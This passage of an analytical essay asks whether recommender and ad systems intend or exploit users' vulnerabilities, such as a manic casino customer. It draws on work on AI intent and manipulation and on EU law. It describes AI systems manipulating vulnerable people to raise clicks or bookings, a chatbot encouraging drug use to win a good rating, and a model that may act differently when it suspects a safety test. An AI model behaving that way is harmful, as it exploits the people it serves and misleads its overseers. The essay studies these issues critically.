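Suppose the agitating post has an 11% chance of a click, so a system that ranks posts by the next click also shows it first. This system would make the same choice even if the noisy street were going to upset her, because 11% is still more than 10%. Her restlessness is a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car. The user sees the same post and loses the same sleep in both cases.

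It isn't clear that a next-click model intends the click. Training rewards it equally for correctly predicting that a user will click and that they won't. Only the step that sorts posts by these forecasts favours clicks, so if anything intends clicks, it is the whole ranking system.

A system can exploit a vulnerability without intending either the vulnerability or the harm. In the casino case, the woman's manic episode began before the advertisement appeared. An agent can't intend an outcome that it doesn't believe it can influence, so a system that only takes advantage of her mania doesn't intend the mania, though it may intend the booking. Her financial loss is a side effect for the ad system, which would show the same advertisement even if she were certain to lose the money some other way.

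This result depends on which kind of intent matters. Ward and colleagues define direct intent, which covers only outcomes the agent wants. Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which covers side effects the agent foresees as almost certain. A model that outputs only the probability of a booking does not estimate what the woman will lose, so it lacks the foresight that indirect intent requires.

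Intending to hold someone's attention can be harmless. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that maximises viewing time. It can show a user either something she likes or something addictive, and she will watch whichever it shows. When it shows her the addictive video, it intends her to watch. By the same reasoning, it also intends her to watch when it shows her a comedy she enjoys.

### Testing for intent from the outside

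Researchers can rarely read a system's goals directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition. The investigator guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs right to collect a coin. One trained agent kept running to the end of the level even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so collecting the coin was not its reason for running. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change its behaviour.

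An auditor could try this on an ad system by adding a completed casino booking to the woman's record. If the casino ads then stop, the system passes the test for intending the booking, but it may have learned only that people who have just booked seldom book again. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for systems that behave more like rational agents.

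Language models are better candidates because they respond to new information in the prompt. When a user asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, it told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

The same method could test the chatbot that encouraged a restaurant owner to take methamphetamine. An investigator could add a line to the owner's message saying that he will give the conversation a top rating whatever the answer. If the chatbot then advises him not to take the drug, it was probably encouraging him to get a good rating.

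But changing the prompt to secure the outcome may also affect the model's behaviour in other ways. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. A literal reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it more cautious. Mentioning ratings might similarly make the chatbot behave as it would in a safety test.

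### Whether a ranker can exploit anyone

Some definitions of manipulation don't require intent. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, compare definitions along four axes:

- Incentive: the behaviour raises the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: the system "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how the behaviour affects an objective.
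- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm: on one proposal, the person is worse off than she would have been without the system's action.

The casino advertisement clearly meets the first condition, since showing it to the woman brings more bookings. It is also partly covert, because she knows it is an advertisement but not why it appeared this week. Whether it harms her depends on what she would have done otherwise. If she had already decided to go to a casino, the advertisement may have made no difference. Intent is the hardest condition for a simple ranker to meet.

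Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. As Carroll and colleagues report, Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional and covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. Baron requires only that the manipulator has an aim and is reckless about how to achieve it.

On a strict view, a ranker can't exploit anyone, because exploiting a weakness means recognising it as a weakness and planning to use it. The ad system has at most a number that rises when people stop sleeping and start spending. It doesn't believe that the woman is ill or will regret the booking. By the same standard, floodwater doesn't exploit the poor when it collects in the cheapest houses because they stand on the lowest ground.

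The opposing view is that systematic selection for profit through the vulnerability is enough to count as exploitation. Strümke and colleagues write that a system can exploit vulnerabilities "automatically" through its optimisation. Biologists similarly describe a tapeworm as exploiting its host without attributing beliefs to it. The comparison with floodwater also fails, because water gains nothing from flooding cheap houses that would make it return to them. Training reinforces the choice of manic users because their bookings count as success, and if bookings stopped counting, retraining would remove the pattern.

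This second view seems better for deciding whether a system needs to change, since the woman needs protection whether or not the model has beliefs. It doesn't treat all profit from a person's condition as exploitation. A pharmacy profits from people in pain, but it usually leaves them better off. The strict view is more useful for deciding who is to blame, and a ranker that only predicts bookings is a poor candidate for blame. Carroll and colleagues stress that attributing intent to a system doesn't absolve its designers.

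They use "incidentally" more narrowly than Strümke and colleagues do, giving the example of a system that manipulates someone by random chance, perhaps while trying out actions. A ranker that picks manic users every week because doing so improves its results isn't acting by chance, but the exploitation is still incidental in the sense that nobody intended it.

Exploitation also doesn't have to be covert. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because someone who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls covertness a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that it can backfire as a test. The casino might truthfully tell the woman that she is seeing its offer because people who are active at night often book. During a manic episode, she might read this, accept it and book anyway.

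### Evidence about companies and advertisers

For a company, the relevant evidence is what its staff chose, what they knew and what they did next. Training a model on bookings is an ordinary commercial choice, so it reveals little about intent. The choice is more informative if the company had an alternative and knew how the two differed.

In the invented audit, erasing the mania direction reduced the casino's bookings by about 18, all from manic users. A manager who saw only the total would choose the original model without knowing anything about mania. If the manager also knew where the extra bookings came from, choosing the original would mean knowingly profiting from people in a manic episode.

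The choice of inputs can also help show whether exploitation is deliberate. Engineers might add the hour of each visit because it improves predictions. It would be harder to find an innocent reason for giving a betting company's marketing model the number of days since a customer last tried to quit gambling, unless the model used it to stop the marketing.

Internal documents can show what a company wanted its measurements for. According to Strümke and colleagues, the leaked Facebook document about insecure teenagers outlined how to target "moments when young people need a confidence boost" and showed an interest in helping advertisers reach young people when they wanted to lose weight. If that description is accurate, somebody had considered a commercial use for the measurements. The document doesn't prove that any advertiser used them, and Facebook denied offering such targeting.

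Gaps in what a company measures are harder to interpret. A betting company may record revenue by the hour but never check whether its night-time customers are more likely to ask to close their accounts. This could be an oversight, but it looks more deliberate if an analyst proposed the check and a manager refused because the company might have to act on the result.

Companies can correct a by-product once they notice it. Carroll and colleagues point out that recommender companies have had to deliberately lower the ranking of angry posts and clickbait. This suggests that their systems had been favouring these posts, perhaps without anyone intending it. Companies could probably do the same with casino advertisements for people who have suddenly stopped sleeping.

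Advertisers themselves choose which results to report as conversions, which customers to upload as examples, and which hours to bid for. A casino that reports only heavy losses chooses a target close to addiction, but it may think of heavy losers simply as high-value customers. This innocent explanation is weaker if its safer-gambling team has flagged many of these customers and the casino keeps using them as examples.

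The two companies may also each have only part of the knowledge, with the platform seeing that the woman is awake at 4 a.m. and the casino seeing how much she loses. Each could then honestly deny knowing that the advertisement exploits mania. An investigator would therefore need to look at what they told each other, such as an email in which the casino asks for more guests who book before dawn.

### A company that finds the effect and keeps it

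Suppose an engineer at the platform runs the erasure test in March. She finds that many manic users see the casino advertisement only because the model uses information about their episodes. Erasing that information would mean about 18 fewer bookings, so her manager decides to leave the model unchanged. The code is the same in April as it was in February, when the exploitation was incidental.

One could argue that the exploitation is still incidental. The platform wants bookings and would prefer that the manic users could afford them. Every large company also knows that its products will harm someone. A carmaker, for example, knows that some buyers will crash, but it doesn't deliberately injure them.

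However, the carmaker would earn just as much if nobody crashed, whereas the platform would lose 18 bookings by fixing its model. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the manager keeps the model in order to get bookings that result from people's mania, because he would have no reason to reject the fix if other customers were certain to make up the 18 bookings. That seems enough to call the exploitation deliberate from March onwards, even though the customers' losses are only a foreseen side effect for the platform.

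The casino's position is different because its revenue is what guests lose at the tables. It wouldn't need them to gamble if it were certain to get the same money anyway. By the same definition, a casino directly intends the losses of all its guests, including those who gamble happily within their means. Once it learns that some of them are gambling because of a manic episode, it can no longer treat their losses as the result of free choices.

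Real cases rarely provide evidence as clear as the engineer's. Meta's researchers, for example, had only a correlation between teenagers' feelings about their bodies and the posts they saw. A company in that position doesn't know that its ranking exploits anyone, but it has a reason to find out. If it routinely compares versions of its feed, it could run a randomised test. Managers who refuse the test to avoid learning the answer come close to the recklessness in Baron's account.

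A company also needs time to act, so how long the exploitation continued matters less than what the company did during that time. A company that spends three months testing a repair, and switches off casino advertisements for the affected group in the meantime, is different from one that leaves the engineer's report unanswered for three months.

Making so much depend on knowledge creates a serious problem, because a company that never studies its users has no damaging study to leak. If courts treat internal research mainly as proof of guilt, lawyers will presumably advise companies to do less of it. Regulators could reduce this incentive by requiring the research, or by judging companies on what they could easily have discovered. The Court of Appeal rejected the second approach for consent in RTM's case, but left open whether what a company could have discovered matters for fairness.

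### What different observations add

Most of the evidence fits an incidental explanation when taken alone:

| Observation | Incidental explanation | What it adds towards deliberateness |
|---|---|---|
| Manic users get higher scores for a casino advertisement | They book more often, perhaps because of age or past travel | Almost nothing |
| A probe can detect mania in the embedding | The information helps with other predictions, or isn't used | Nothing about aims |
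| Erasing the mania direction changes who sees the advertisement | Training found a pattern that predicts bookings | Shows use, and gives the company notice if it sees the result |
| The pattern disappears when bookings no longer count as a reward | Any by-product of optimisation would disappear too | Shows that the objective sustains the pattern |
| A planning system stops showing agitating posts once the user's restlessness is guaranteed | The system learned a rule that happens to fit | Suggests that the system was causing restlessness as a means |
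| A chatbot writes that it will use a customer's weakness | The text may be a justification, or a response to the prompt | Weak evidence about the model, but clear notice to a developer who reads it |
| A casino reports only heavy losses as conversions | It wants high-value customers | Shows a choice of target close to addiction |
| An internal study finds a link with vulnerable users, and nobody acts | The link may not be causal, or the study may not have reached anyone able to act | Shows that the company had a reason to investigate |
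| Managers see that a repair works and reject it because it reduces sales | The repair may have had other costs | Strong evidence of knowing continuation |

The timing of an observation can matter as much as its content. If the company had an erasure result before it decided to keep the model, the result is evidence about what the company knew, but if an outside auditor first finds the same result two years later, it is evidence only about the model, at least until the company receives the report.

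### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Intent is difficult to prove in practice. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Willis, who notes that most American laws on deceptive trading don't require intent, but courts still treat it as key evidence.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act avoids part of this difficulty. It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies when a system has "the objective, or the effect," of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator therefore doesn't have to prove that the company aimed to distort anyone's behaviour.

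A company could still argue that the word "exploits" implies awareness of the vulnerability. On this reading, the ban would cover a company that knowingly uses a weakness without aiming to distort behaviour, but not one whose model found the weakness unaided. That would exclude many of the cases in which a system distorts behaviour without being intended to. It also fits poorly with recital 29 in the Act's introductory text, under which a company need not have intended significant harm.

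The European Commission published guidelines on the Act's prohibitions in February 2025. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the neighbouring ban on manipulative techniques applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. This reading is broad, since Article 5(1)(a) refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* had proposed using incentives, intent and covertness to identify such techniques. The law firm Freshfields points out that the guidelines aren't binding, that each case needs its own assessment, and that the Court of Justice of the EU has the final word.

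The Act's list of vulnerabilities is narrower than Strümke and colleagues' definition. A 14-year-old is covered because of her age. The Act relies on an EU directive to define disability, and that directive covers long-term mental impairments as well as physical ones, so bipolar disorder probably qualifies, but an evening of sadness doesn't. Gambling addiction is less certain, because the Act doesn't mention it and a company could dispute whether it is a disability. A gambler deep in debt might be covered through his economic situation instead.

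The casino could also dispute causation, arguing that mania distorted the woman's behaviour and the advertisement merely appeared at the time. A regulator could answer by comparing manic users who saw the advertisement with similar users who, by chance, did not. If the first group booked far more often, the advertisement changed what they did. The regulator would still have to show that the resulting losses were significant harm.

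The Act doesn't exempt advertising, but under Recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, aren't in themselves harmful manipulation. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* describes the European Commission's guidelines as linking the ban on manipulation to the prevention of harmful AI-driven advertisements. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines list targeted advertising as potentially legitimate under the separate ban on social scoring, but that listing doesn't settle whether a particular advertisement exploits a disability.

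In July 2026 the Commission made a preliminary finding under another law, the Digital Services Act, that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Meta's Facebook and Instagram may break the rules (Fakti.bg, *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*). Infinite scrolling and autoplay affect everyone who uses the apps, so a regulator can object to them without showing that a model picks out vulnerable people.

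### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a further law, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on the text, and there is no timeline, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question its scope, its coherence and how effectively it would protect people.

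The proposal would widen the definition of a vulnerable consumer. The 2005 directive refers to "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new text adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". That could cover a bereavement, and perhaps a severe gambling addiction, without anyone having to decide whether it is a disability.

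A trader would not need to know about the vulnerability for this general rule to apply. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that authorities would judge a practice from the point of view of a vulnerable group if the trader could reasonably foresee that it would mainly affect that group. A betting company might well foresee that offers triggered by abnormally high activity will reach people with an addiction. It would be harder to prove that a hotel chain could foresee what a platform's model had learned about mania. The rule is also hard to apply to advertisements that reach many people who aren't vulnerable.

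The specific rules on personalisation require more knowledge on the trader's part. Traders could not use profiling to set prices in ways reasonably likely to harm people whom they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors or vulnerable. The equivalent rule for advertising covers only minors. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising omits it. Traders would also not have to process extra data to find out who is vulnerable.

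Reasonable certainty is a poor standard here because predictions can be profitable without it. In the first casino example, night activity raised the probability of mania to only about 20%, yet targeting people by their night activity more than doubled bookings. A trader with a similar signal could profit by charging higher prices to the people it flagged, while being far from certain that any one of them was ill.

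A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes another part of the proposal that doesn't depend on certainty. It would bar traders from basing advertising on profiling that uses special categories of personal data, including health data. Online platforms already face this ban under the Digital Services Act, and the proposal would extend it to other traders, such as a betting company advertising in its own app. A diagnosis is clearly health data, but it is less clear whether the ban covers an unnamed latent feature that rises when a customer stops sleeping and starts spending.
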